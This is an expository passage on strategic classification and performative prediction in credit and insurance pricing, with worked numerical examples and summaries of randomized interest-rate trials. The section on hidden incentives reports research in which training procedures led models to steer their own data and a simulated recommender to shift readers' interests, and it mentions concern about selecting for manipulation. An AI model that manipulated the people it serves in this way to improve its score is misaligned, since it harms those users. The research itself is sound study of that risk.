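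To see what gaming does to the insurer's data, suppose that half of its drivers are fast, with a 15% chance of a claim each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The insurer can't see who is who, but 80% of the fast drivers and 20% of the careful ones have red cars. In its records, 13% of red cars and 7% of gray ones have a claim each year. At $3,000 a claim, the pure premium is $390 for red and $210 for gray. Now suppose half of the red-car owners repaint their cars gray and drive as they always have. The claim rate for gray cars rises to 9%, and the insurer collects $60 too little on each. When it refits the model, the gray-car premium rises to $270, so drivers who had gray cars all along pay $60 more because other drivers repainted theirs.

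If automatic brakes cut every driver's risk by a fifth, a driver who installs them to get a discount lowers his expected claims along with his premium. But careful drivers may also be more likely to buy the brakes, which would make the brakes look more effective in the insurer's records than they are. A fast driver who installed them would then lower his risk, but get a bigger discount than that reduction justified.

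Hardt and colleagues treat all changes as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, instead ask how to reward people so that they put their effort into something useful. Each person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features that result:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function whose returns may diminish.

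Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose every hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, every hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework, and every hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the two count equally, studying earns the most, with 4 points in total against 3 for cheating or copying, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark.

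Whether such a scheme exists depends on how easily students can replace studying with something else. Matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of each would be enough, and no scheme that rewards higher marks could get students to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a scheme can get students to study exactly when no mix of other activities earns the same marks in less time, and that if any such scheme works, one based on a weighted sum of the marks works too. Similarly, a car insurer could spread its discount over several measures that careful driving improves together but that a driver would have to fake one by one.

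### Incentives require causal knowledge

To design a discount that reduces claims, an insurer has to know how each action affects them, and insurers often don't. Suppose drivers who have taken a safety course make fewer claims. The course may have taught them something, or careful drivers may be more likely to take it. The discount reduces claims only if the course works, and the claims records may look the same either way.

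Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that there is no way around this. They define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before],

where Y is an outcome the firm wants more of, such as repayment. Imagine a procedure that takes past data and people's costs, and either returns a rule with positive improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Give it the data on courses and safe driving, with costs that make course-taking the only thing people can change. If it returns a rule, courses must improve driving. If it reports failure, they don't. One such query for each pair of directly linked variables would reveal which one influences the other, and past data alone generally can't settle that. The procedure must therefore have causal knowledge from somewhere.

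Miller and colleagues leave open the possibility of good incentives, since a firm can get the knowledge it needs by running experiments. They also show that constructing the cost functions used in the social burden theorem takes the same kind of knowledge. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes a related problem. To learn the best rule, a firm needs the outcomes that follow people's responses to that rule, which it doesn't have until it deploys the rule.

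A pricing rule that uses no causes of risk can still lead applicants to reduce their risk if the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to change a cause. For example, an inspection certificate doesn't prevent accidents, but a discount for certified cars will get brakes repaired if repairing them is easier than forging the certificate.

### Predictors that resist gaming

Kühne and colleagues ask what a firm can do when it has past data and knows which variables customers can change, but doesn't know how hard those changes are for them or exactly what they want. One answer is to predict the outcome only from its direct causes. Customers can then change the prediction only by changing a cause, and doing so doesn't alter how the causes affect the outcome. This requires that no hidden trait influences both a cause and the outcome, as carefulness does in the brakes example.

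This protection makes the insurer's prices less accurate. Without color, it would charge all its drivers $300, even though color was somewhat informative about risk before people began to game it. The insurer also risks adverse selection if its competitors still use color.

A larger set of variables, called the "stable blanket", can sometimes recover part of the lost accuracy. It contains the direct causes of the outcome, the consequences of the outcome that customers can't manipulate directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those consequences. For example, a life insurer may want to know whether an applicant smokes. His answer on a form and the nicotine in his blood are both consequences of smoking, but he can change the answer at will and can't easily fake the blood test. The insurer would therefore leave out the form and use the blood test, along with pharmacy records of nicotine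 patches, which can also produce a positive result. The set is "invariant", meaning that its relation to the outcome stays the same whatever customers do to the variables they can change.

Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket works at least as well as predicting from the direct causes alone in two situations. In the first, the customer tries to make the firm's error as large as possible. In the second, the customer wants a lower (or higher) prediction and weighs it against a cost that doesn't depend on the firm's model, which fairly describes someone shopping for insurance. For customers with other aims, predicting from the direct causes can work better.

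The stable blanket isn't always the best choice overall either, because it can discard a variable that customers can barely distort. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is a coin toss and the stable blanket is empty, so the firm predicts 50% every time and has an average squared error of 0.25. Another variable matches the toss, except that customers can make it wrong with probability p. If p is 10%, a firm that uses this variable has an average squared error of at most 0.09.

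In simulations, a model that used every variable did well when customers could change little, but its error rose sharply as they could change more. The error rose much less for a model that used only the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues also ran the game on a laboratory device that shines light past a row of sensors, with a computer acting as the customer. The makers of the device had published a partial causal graph, but the data contradicted what the graph seemed to imply, probably because of a hidden influence such as background light. A method that didn't use the graph, and instead selected variables whose relation to the outcome held across three sets of training data, found a better set. The causal graph of car accidents will be harder to get right than that of a laboratory device, but an insurer could try a similar method with data from several regions. A relation that held across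 regions may still fail, however, once customers have a reason to change their data.

### Knowledge, effort and cost

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the literature as "far from being applicable in real social settings". One reason is that the literature usually assumes that everyone wants the positive decision, knows the rule, responds to it in the best way, and has the same costs, which the firm knows. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) states these assumptions openly.

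In the cutoff example, the better cutoff depends on how many applicants game the score. Suppose that only a share s of the applicants who would gain from buying points do so. A cutoff of 700 then wrongly accepts a share s of the people scoring 650 to 699. A cutoff of 750 wrongly refuses a share 1 − s of those scoring 700 to 749, because they don't buy the points that the lender expected them to buy. The two groups are equally large, so the higher cutoff makes fewer errors only if s is more than half. If s is less than half, the lender does better to ignore gaming. Milli and colleagues consider optimal responses unlikely in practice, and suggest that a firm could raise its cutoff gradually as people learn the rule.

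Hardt and colleagues got a more encouraging result with data on review spam from a Brazilian social network. Their method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard gaming was. The gaming was simulated, however, and spammers probably work harder at beating a filter than most borrowers do at raising a credit score.

Lenders and insurers rarely publish their formulas, so customers have to guess. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people estimate the hidden rule from available data, such as other people's applications and results. Secrecy is not a dependable defense, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders. People may also respond to an old rule. If applicants still believe the cutoff is 700 after the lender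 has moved it to 750, one with 680 spends $40 to reach 700 and is refused, and a qualified one with 710 does nothing and is also refused. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that when people respond to a weighted average of past rules, the decision-maker can make many times more mistakes in the worst case. Customers can also misjudge what would help them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who misunderstand the rule or the causes behind it.

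Errors about cost matter just as much. If a point really costs $1, a cutoff of 750 lets in everybody from 650 up. If it costs $4, the same cutoff shuts out qualified people below 725. A firm can learn about costs by trying a series of rules and watching how applicants respond, as in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), and researchers have estimated them in field experiments. But the firm's decisions can change the costs. When many lenders reward the same feature, businesses may start selling it, as they did with places on strangers' credit card accounts. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that knows its current rule will affect the later cost of gaming, but doesn't know by how much.

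People can also respond by not applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who must pass a screening model and then take a costly test that reveals whether they are qualified. They don't know the screening rule, only the share of people like them who turned out to be qualified after passing the screen. If the test costs 40% of what the job is worth, candidates from a group where that share is 35% don't apply. Since the share depends on the screening model, the firm can, under mild conditions, determine which groups apply without rejecting anyone. If a lender's applicants faced a similar choice, the lender would have no applications or repayment records from the people its model deterred.

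## When the objective rewards a model for changing its customers

A lender that knows how its quotes affect defaults can reduce its prediction error by changing how many people default. For the lender whose default rate is 0.06 + 0.25p when it quotes a default probability of p, retraining brings the quote to 8%, and 8% of borrowers then default. That prediction is correct, but a quote of 0% has a smaller average error.

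### Quotes that make defaults easier to predict

The lender's loss on each borrower is (y − p)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If a share d of the borrowers default, the average loss is

d(1 − p)² + (1 − d)p² = (d − p)² + d(1 − d).

The term (d − p)² measures how far the quote, p, is from the actual default rate, d. d(1 − d) measures how hard it is to tell which borrowers will default, and is highest when half of them do and zero when all or none of them do. If the quote has no effect on d, the lender can reduce only (d − p)², by quoting d. If the quote does affect d, the lender can also reduce d(1 − d), by pushing the default rate toward 0% or 100%.

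Substituting d = 0.06 + 0.25p gives

L(p) = 0.06 + 0.13p + 0.5p².

This rises with p from the start, so the lowest loss is 0.06, at a quote of 0%. In a riskier pool, where the default rate is 0.60 + 0.25p, the stable quote is 80% and the loss is

L(p) = 0.60 − 0.95p + 0.5p².

Its slope is p − 0.95, so the loss is lowest at a quote of 95%.

| Pool | Quote | Borrowers who default | (d − p)² | d(1 − d) | Loss |
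|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 8% (stable) | 8% | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.0736 |
| Safer | 0% (lowest loss) | 6% | 0.0036 | 0.0564 | 0.0600 |
| Riskier | 80% (stable) | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Riskier | 95% (lowest loss) | 83.75% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |

Both loss-minimizing quotes are miscalibrated, meaning they don't match the share of borrowers who default. Borrowers in the safer pool benefit at the lender's expense. Two fewer in every hundred default, but if each default costs 60% of the loan, a quote of 0% leaves the lender short by 3.6% of what it lent. Borrowers in the riskier pool are worse off because the higher charge causes another 375 in every 10,000 to default, yet the lender's measured accuracy improves.

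When higher quotes cause defaults and fewer than half of the borrowers default at the stable quote, a slightly lower quote always reduces the prediction loss. Few lenders would serve a pool in which most people default, so a lender that set quotes to minimize this loss would usually charge too little.

Insurance can work the other way, because a high premium may make drivers more careful. Suppose that when an insurer quotes a risk of p, the share of drivers who make a claim is 0.10 − 0.2p. The stable quote, which matches the claim rate it produces, is 8.3%. But the prediction loss is lowest at a quote of 14.3%, when only 7.1% of drivers claim, so an insurer that minimizes this loss charges its customers for twice their actual risk.

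Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, prove the general result for yes-or-no outcomes whose probability changes linearly with the prediction. The loss-minimizing prediction is too close to 0% or 100% if the probability moves in the same direction as the prediction, and too close to 50% if it moves in the opposite direction. When each percentage-point change in the prediction moves the probability by at least half a point in the same direction, the loss-minimizing prediction is always 0% or 100%. This bias can be beneficial. In one of their examples, a company overstates how well a drug works, and the placebo effect then makes the drug work better.

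### Other ways of keeping score

Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he believes. That guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, but most later work left it unstated.

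Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that without the assumption, under mild conditions, the best-scoring prediction almost never matches the outcome it produces. They also give an upper limit on the mismatch for squared error, which with two possible outcomes is the strength of the response times the prediction's distance from 50%. The riskier pool reaches that limit, since 0.25 × 45 points is 11.25 points, the gap between 95% and 83.75%.

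When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, but an error at a prediction of two thirds might then be penalized millions of times as heavily as the same error at one half. With three or more outcomes (no claim, a small claim, a large claim), Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan had already shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating a yes-or-no outcome, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

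A firm could instead require predictions that come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a firm can always find such predictions efficiently when they affect only the outcome, even if the outcome jumps in response to tiny changes in them. But he also shows that they can have the largest error of any available model. For example, if borrowers always default at the predicted rate, any predicted rate comes true. That includes 50%, which has the largest possible error because each loan is as likely to default as to be repaid.

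Most firms care more about profit than accuracy, and pursuing profit moves the lender's quote in the other direction. In the safer pool, each point on the quote adds 0.6 points to the interest rate and 0.15 points to default losses (ignoring the interest that defaulters fail to pay). The lender keeps the other 0.45 points, so it gains from raising the quote until too many borrowers leave. If each point above 8% drives away a tenth of the original borrowers, the most profitable quote is 13%. At that quote, half of the borrowers leave and 9.25% of the rest default.

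### Which training methods find these quotes

A model can do well after deployment by fitting the current data or by changing the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and split a new model's loss into its loss on today's data plus the change in loss that its deployment causes. For a lender in the riskier pool that now quotes an 80% default risk, raising the quote to 95% increases the loss on today's records from 0.16 to 0.1825. Deployment then changes the default rate and lowers the loss by 0.034, to below 0.16. An analyst who works only from today's records misses this reduction and rejects the change.

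A lender's quote depends on how the lender chooses among models, even if it always uses the same measure of error.

| How the lender chooses | Quote in the riskier pool |
|---|---|
| One fit to old loans that carried no charge for default risk | 60% |
| Repeated refits to the latest loans | 80% |
| Trying out quotes and keeping the one with the lowest loss after deployment | 95% |
| Giving each branch its own model and copying the best-scoring one | drifts toward 95% |

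The single fit is badly wrong once the lender uses it, because 75% of the borrowers default. Repeated refitting corrects this error and stops at the stable quote. Neither method compares the outcomes that different quotes would cause, so either could find 95% only by accident.

A search over deployed models does compare them. The simplest version is to change the quote a little and continue in that direction if the loss falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe methods that use all the data from each trial to rule out other quotes. Suppose the lender has tried 80% and knows that changing the quote by one point changes the default rate by at most a quarter of a point. On the lender's existing records, a quote of 10% would have a loss of 0.65, and the resulting change in defaults could not bring that below 0.51, so the lender can rule out 10% without trying it. In one of Tsoy and colleagues'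 simulations, a learner made extreme predictions at random for four rounds, used the results to estimate the response, and soon settled close to the loss-minimizing prediction.

Branch managers can run such a search without meaning to. Suppose a bank's branches quote anything from 75% to 85%. The branch at 85% has a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.169 for the branch at 75%, so head office copies the model that quotes 85%. If the branches keep making small changes of their own, the quotes drift upward because each model is tested on the borrowers it priced itself. If head office tested every model on the same set of past loans, it would choose the one whose quote was closest to the default rate in those loans.

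Random variation in the loss slows this drift considerably. For the difference in loss to be twice its standard error, the bank needs about 5,300 borrowers at each quote to tell 95% from 80%, and about 225,000 at each to tell 81% from 80%.

### Hidden incentives

A firm's quotes also depend on the period over which it measures success. Suppose quotes take a year to affect borrowers, so this year's default rate is fixed at 80% and next year's will be 0.60 + 0.25p, where p is this year's quote. A lender that counts only this year's loss quotes 80%. By Tsoy and colleagues' formula, a lender that counts both years equally quotes 88%, even though it knows this year's rate is 80%, because the higher quote raises next year's rate from 80% to 82%, which is easier to predict. Its total loss over the two years falls from 0.320 to 0.314.

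In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a training method could start making such investments that nobody had asked for. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for feedback-driven drift, a change in a model's data caused by the model's own use. They call an incentive for this shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

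The researchers built two small tests. In the first, a model predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict at the next step. In the second, an agent repeatedly chose to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward one step later by a full point. The researchers set the agent's objective to its immediate reward alone, so it should always have defected.

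Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with slightly altered settings. With large populations the learners often failed, although the measure of success hadn't changed. One reason was that the outer loop judged learners over more than one step, but some failed even when it judged a single step at a time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is now rewarded for its own earlier choice, and selection favors it. Q-learning, a training method, failed because of the same correlation in three of five runs without an outer loop, so removing the outer loop doesn't guarantee safety.

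The third experiment simulated a news service. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify feedback, but not how strong the feedback is among real readers.

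Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests, except in some cases with small populations and very short intervals, but had little effect in the news simulation. A bank could try something similar by rotating its models among branches, but a model would still benefit if all the models were steering customers in the same direction.

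In later theoretical work, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining and gradient descent lead to predictions that match their outcomes, as long as each update treats the outcome as given. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that keep correcting their calibration as data arrive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) extends the worry to human outer loops, in which people repeatedly retrain and tune a model. It suggests that a company doing this to a recommender for short-term results might end up selecting for manipulation that raises long-term profits, but adds that this is hard to establish from outside because most of these systems are proprietary.

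### How far a firm can move its customers

Steering pays only if customers respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power*. For each model f that a firm could deploy, take the expected distance between a person's data now, z(u), and the same person's data under f, and average it over all N people. The firm's performative power is the largest such average:

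P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

If the lender in the safer pool, which now quotes 8%, can choose any quote from 0% to 20%, the largest change it can cause is a rise in the default rate from 8% to 11%. Its performative power, P, is therefore 3 percentage points when distance is the change in a borrower's default probability. *Performative Power* proves that steering can improve on an ordinary fit to past data by at most 4L_zP, where L_z is again the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For this lender the limit is 0.12, about nine times the 0.0136 it would gain. The limit is more informative for a firm with almost no power, because such a firm can do little better than fit its model to the data it has.

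Customers with good alternatives are harder for a firm to influence. In a version of the model where applicants change their data to get accepted, they will put no more effort or money into this than acceptance is worth to them beyond their next best option, which caps the firm's power. The firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person. If two identical firms compete for customers who always choose the better offer, both end up at the lowest cutoff at which they don't lose money, because a firm would lose its customers by raising the cutoff and lose money on them by lowering it.

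Competition also weakens steering when customers don't all switch at once. Suppose several lenders serve the riskier pool, each tries to minimize its own prediction error, and the default rate depends on the average of their quotes. A single lender would quote 95%. Two would each quote 86%, and ten would each quote 81%, because each has less effect on the average. *Performative Power* proves that as the number of firms grows, their models approach a stable one, and that firms that collude act like a monopoly. Competition lowers the profit-maximizing lender's quote too. If each extra point drives away half of its original borrowers instead of a tenth, its best quote falls from 13% to 9%.

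A firm or a regulator can put a lower bound on performative power with one experiment, because performative power is the largest effect the firm could have, and that is at least as large as the effect of any change it makes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomized study of online search in which moving the top result down the page cut its traffic by as much as 66%. Randomizing interest rates would give a lender the same kind of bound.

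### Passive fitting and price optimization

Insurers and lenders mostly fit their risk models to the claims and defaults already in their records. This procedure doesn't reward a model for changing customers' behavior, however flexible the model is. That is a good reason to doubt that claims models have learned to manipulate how people drive.

Steering requires an outer loop that compares the results of different prices. Price optimization is one such loop, in which the firm estimates how customers would respond to each price it could charge and chooses the most profitable price. This can lead to price walking, in which an insurer raises renewal prices for customers it expects to stay.

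The firm may not need to try new prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that records each customer's quote and uses it as an extra input when predicting the outcome. If past quotes varied partly at random, the method works, and the firm can test any number of pricing rules on a computer. The method can fail if every quote was a smooth, fixed function of the customer's characteristics, as quotes from a GLM often are, because the data can't separate the effect of the price from that of the characteristics. An insurer that has only fitted its models passively may therefore lack the data to steer customers well, and a price experiment would supply them.

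Steering customers to improve accuracy leaves evidence, because the quotes stop matching the outcomes, but steering them for profit may not. The lender that charges as if 13% of its borrowers will default can keep a separate risk model that correctly predicts 9.25%, and a regulator who tests only the risk model will find nothing wrong with it.

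## Randomized trials of how interest rates affect default

Perdomo and colleagues call it a self-fulfilling prophecy when a bank's high interest rate causes the default that the bank predicted, but they don't estimate how strong the effect is. Lenders in South Africa, Mexico and China have assigned interest rates at random, so researchers can measure how borrowers respond.

### Why a bank may turn down a higher rate

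Banks often refuse applicants who would pay a higher interest rate, whereas a seller with too many customers normally raises the price. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, argued that banks do this because a higher rate can reduce their return. It can drive away safer borrowers and lead those who stay to take more risk.

Raising interest rates can drive away safer borrowers. Suppose a bank lends $100 to each firm in a group. Eight in ten firms have a project that always returns $115. The rest have a project that returns $230 half the time and nothing otherwise, and a firm whose project fails repays nothing. At 15% interest, every firm borrows, though the safe ones only break even, and the bank gets back an average of $103.50 per loan. At 16%, the safe firms leave because they would lose money. The risky firms stay because they repay only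 when they succeed, and the bank's average falls to $58 per loan.

Higher interest rates can also lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose every firm borrows $100 and can choose between a project that returns $130 with 90% probability and one that returns $138 with 50% probability. At 20% interest, a successful firm keeps $10 from the safer project or $18 from the riskier one, so both are worth $9 on average. At any higher rate, firms prefer the riskier project, and the bank's average receipts fall from $108 to about $60. The bank therefore earns the most at 20% and would refuse a borrower who offered 25%, even if it had more applicants than money to lend.

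Stiglitz and Weiss argue that such rationing can happen, not that it always does. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets*, notes that other economists had since shown that the rationing disappears from the 1981 model if firms can raise money by selling shares, which households can't do.

If safe customers leave, a lender's default rate rises even though the interest rate caused nobody to default. The prophecy is self-fulfilling only if a higher interest rate makes the same person more likely to default.

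### South Africa: the rate offered, the rate charged and the rate promised

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, found a way to separate selection from behavior. They worked with a South African lender that made small loans to low-paid workers, typically at an annual rate of 200%. In 2003 the lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and randomized three rates:

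1. The offer rate appeared in the letter, so it could affect who applied.
2. The contract rate was what the borrower actually paid. For 41% of borrowers it was lower than the offer rate, and they learned this only after the lender had approved them.
3. The future rate applied to later loans. The lender told 47% of clients, once the paperwork was done, that they would keep their low rate for a year if they stayed in good standing.

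If borrowers responded to different offered rates but paid the same contract rate, any difference in their repayment came from who chose to borrow. Among borrowers who responded to the same offered rate, any difference in repayment between those charged different contract rates came from the rate they paid.

The 4,348 people who borrowed typically took about $150 for four months. The lender sent about 12% of accounts to collection, usually after three or more months of missed payments. Each extra percentage point a month on the contract rate raised that share by an estimated 0.1 points, give or take about one point. It also raised the share of months in which borrowers were behind by 0.6 points, from an average of 22%, but this increase was only marginally significant. A point a month is at least 12 points a year, so these are small responses to large differences in price. The offer rate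 had no statistically significant effect, although all the estimates suggested that riskier borrowers accepted higher offers.

The promise about future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21% depending on the measure. Borrowers with the promise owed the same payments as those without it, so the promise must have changed how hard they tried to repay. A borrower who expects a high rate on her next loan whether or not she repays has less reason to repay this one, and a trial that varies only the current rate would not measure this effect.

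The weak result on selection is hard to interpret. An offer at a high rate might attract both riskier people and people who intend to try harder to repay, and the two effects could cancel out. The lender also already knew these clients, so it had less to learn from how they responded to the offer. To include strangers, it wrote to 3,000 people on a purchased mailing list, but only one borrowed.

### Mexico: cheaper credit for 144,000 cardholders

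A larger trial in Mexico removed selection by changing the rates of people who already had a credit card. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) studied a card that a large bank designed for people with little or no credit history. The bank assigned 144,000 cardholders to annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and to a minimum monthly payment of 5% or 10% of what they owed. It kept these terms for 26 months, from 2007 to 2009, without telling the cardholders that they were in a study.

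Among cardholders with the 45% rate and the lower minimum payment, 19% defaulted, meaning they paid less than the minimum three months in a row. Cutting the rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 points. The newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, defaulted far more often (36%), but the rate cut had no detectable effect on them. Castellanos and colleagues suspect that newer customers value the card more because they have fewer other ways to borrow, and so try to keep it whatever the interest rate.

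Senior Mexican regulators predicted, on average, that the cut would lower default by 8.6 points within 18 months, and respondents on a forecasting platform for social scientists predicted 5 points. The actual reduction was 1.03 points.

Castellanos and colleagues also matched the cardholders to social security records and compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with those who didn't. Losing a job raised the chance of default over the next 18 months by 7.6 percentage points, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate cut.

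The difference seems to come from the amount of money involved, since the interest on a small card balance is a small sum. Over 18 months, the cut reduced a cardholder's required payments by 2,917 pesos, or about 160 pesos a month, while cardholders with formal jobs earned roughly 10,000 pesos a month on average. A layoff cost about 21,300 pesos, even after allowing for informal work. Each change moved default by about 0.36 points per 1,000 pesos, which suggests that a peso of interest affects default about as much as a peso of lost pay.

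Cardholders with lower rates bought more but still ended up with less debt, because less interest built up on what they already owed. They kept defaulting less often for nearly three years after the bank returned everyone to a rate of about 55%. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the trial but lowered it by about a point in the years afterward. A lender that refit its model when the trial ended would have concluded that higher minimum payments cause default and missed the later benefit.

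All four rates in the trial were below the roughly 55% that cardholders had paid before, so the trial compares rate cuts of different sizes and doesn't show what happens when a bank raises rates. The bank also included only people who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months.

### China: a discount for approved applicants

DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, analyzed a trial in which selection and behavior could both affect default. In early 2018 a Chinese online lender took 11,180 applicants it had already approved and offered half of them its standard price and the other half a 50% discount on its fees and risk premium. The 12-month loans averaged about $900 and cost a total of 36% of the principal at the standard price and 21.5% at the discounted price.

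At the standard price, 58% of applicants took the loan, compared with 65% at the discount. Charge-offs, the share of promised payments that the lender never recovered, were about 13% at the standard price and about 11% at the discount. They rose by about 1 point for every 10 points added to the cost of the loan. The increase was 1.2 to 1.3 points for applicants with lower credit scores, and about half as large and not statistically significant for those with the best scores.

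The lender showed each applicant only one price, so the trial can't separate riskier people accepting expensive loans from expensive loans causing default. Everyone in the trial had applied before seeing a price, so it leaves out people who expected a high price and never applied.

DeFusco and colleagues calculate that a competitive lender would break even at a price of about 30%. This price is stable in the earlier sense because it covers the costs of the borrowers who accept it. The combined gains for borrowers and lenders would be largest at a price of about 9%, although that estimate relies on extending straight lines well below the prices tested. Even so, they estimate the lost gains at no more than about 0.8% of the loan amount per applicant, because few people turn down a loan over its price.

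### How large a loop the trials imply

In Mexico, a 30-point difference in interest rates changed default by 2.5 points, or 0.083 points of default per point of interest. Suppose a lender adds one point to its rate for each point of default it predicts, and 6% of its borrowers would default without that charge. By the formula for a stable quote, its prediction settles at 0.06 / (1 − 0.083), or about 6.5%. Retraining reaches that value almost immediately, since each refit removes eleven twelfths of the remaining gap. The charge for risk then causes one in twelve defaults, compared with one in four for the hypothetical lender with a slope of 0.25.

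The regulators' forecast would have implied a much stronger loop.

| Effect of a 30-point rate cut in Mexico | Fall in default | Slope | Where a 6% base settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' forecast, 18 months | 8.6 points | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| Social science forecast, 18 months | 5 points | 0.17 | 7.2% |
| Measured, 18 months | 1.03 points | 0.034 | 6.2% |
| Measured, 26 months | 2.5 points | 0.083 | 6.5% |
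| Measured, newest customers, 26 months | none detected | about 0 | about 6.0% |

The estimate of 6.5% combines an annual interest rate with a default rate measured over 26 months. An extra point of annual interest adds up to more than two points over 26 months, so a lender needs to raise its annual rate by only about 0.46 points for each point of default over that period. This reduces the slope to 0.038 and the stable prediction to 6.2%. A lender that recovers part of each defaulted loan can raise its rate by even less.

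The calculation also assumes that borrowers respond to rate increases as they do to cuts, and that default changes linearly with the rate. Castellanos and colleagues found no sign of nonlinearity between 15% and 45%, but many loans have rates below 15%. If the relationship stayed linear down to 0%, all interest would account for 3.75 of the 19 percentage points of default at a 45% rate, or about a fifth. The feedback loop involves only the part of the rate that depends on predicted risk.

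The Chinese trial avoids the mismatch because its prices and losses both cover a 12-month loan. It also includes changes in who borrows, as a lender's own records would. With a slope of 0.1, a lender whose charge-offs would be 6% without a charge for risk ends up with about 6.7%. Some of the extra losses may come from safer applicants declining the loan, so the price may not have caused all of them.

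Both calculations use an average response, but a bank that prices by risk charges its highest rates to the borrowers it considers riskiest. The trials had different results for these borrowers. In Mexico, the newest customers were the most likely to default, and the interest rate had no detectable effect on whether they did. In China, losses rose faster with the interest rate among applicants with low credit scores. If risky borrowers generally behave like the new Mexican cardholders, the self-fulfilling prophecy is weakest for the people it is supposed to harm, but if they behave like the Chinese applicants, it may be somewhat stronger for them than for the average borrower. None of the three lenders used the results to refit a model and reprice the same borrowers, so the trials measure only one step of the feedback loop.

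### Larger debts

A one-point increase in the annual rate costs a cardholder who owes $500 about $5 a year and somebody with a $200,000 mortgage about $2,000. If default depends mainly on how much cash a borrower has left, as the Mexican results suggest, mortgage rates should affect default much more than card rates do.

In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, Fuster and Willen (2017) studied US adjustable-rate mortgages whose payments dropped sharply when market interest rates fell. Halving the payment reduced the delinquency rate by about 55%, which they estimate is roughly the effect of lowering the debt from 145% to 95% of the home's value. The cuts came from market rates rather than a judgment about each borrower, though lenders didn't assign them at random.

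Suppose 10% of borrowers with interest-only mortgages at 6% would fall behind over five years. A rate of 3% would halve their payments and, on this estimate, lower that share to about 4.6%. That is 1.8 points per point of rate, more than 20 times the Mexican figure. But a mortgage lender needs to raise its rate much less for each one-point rise in the share of borrowers expected to fall behind, because many late borrowers catch up and the house secures the loan. If each borrower who falls behind costs the lender 10% of the loan, adding 0.02 points to the rate for five years covers a one-point rise in that share. The slope of the loop is then only 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.036.

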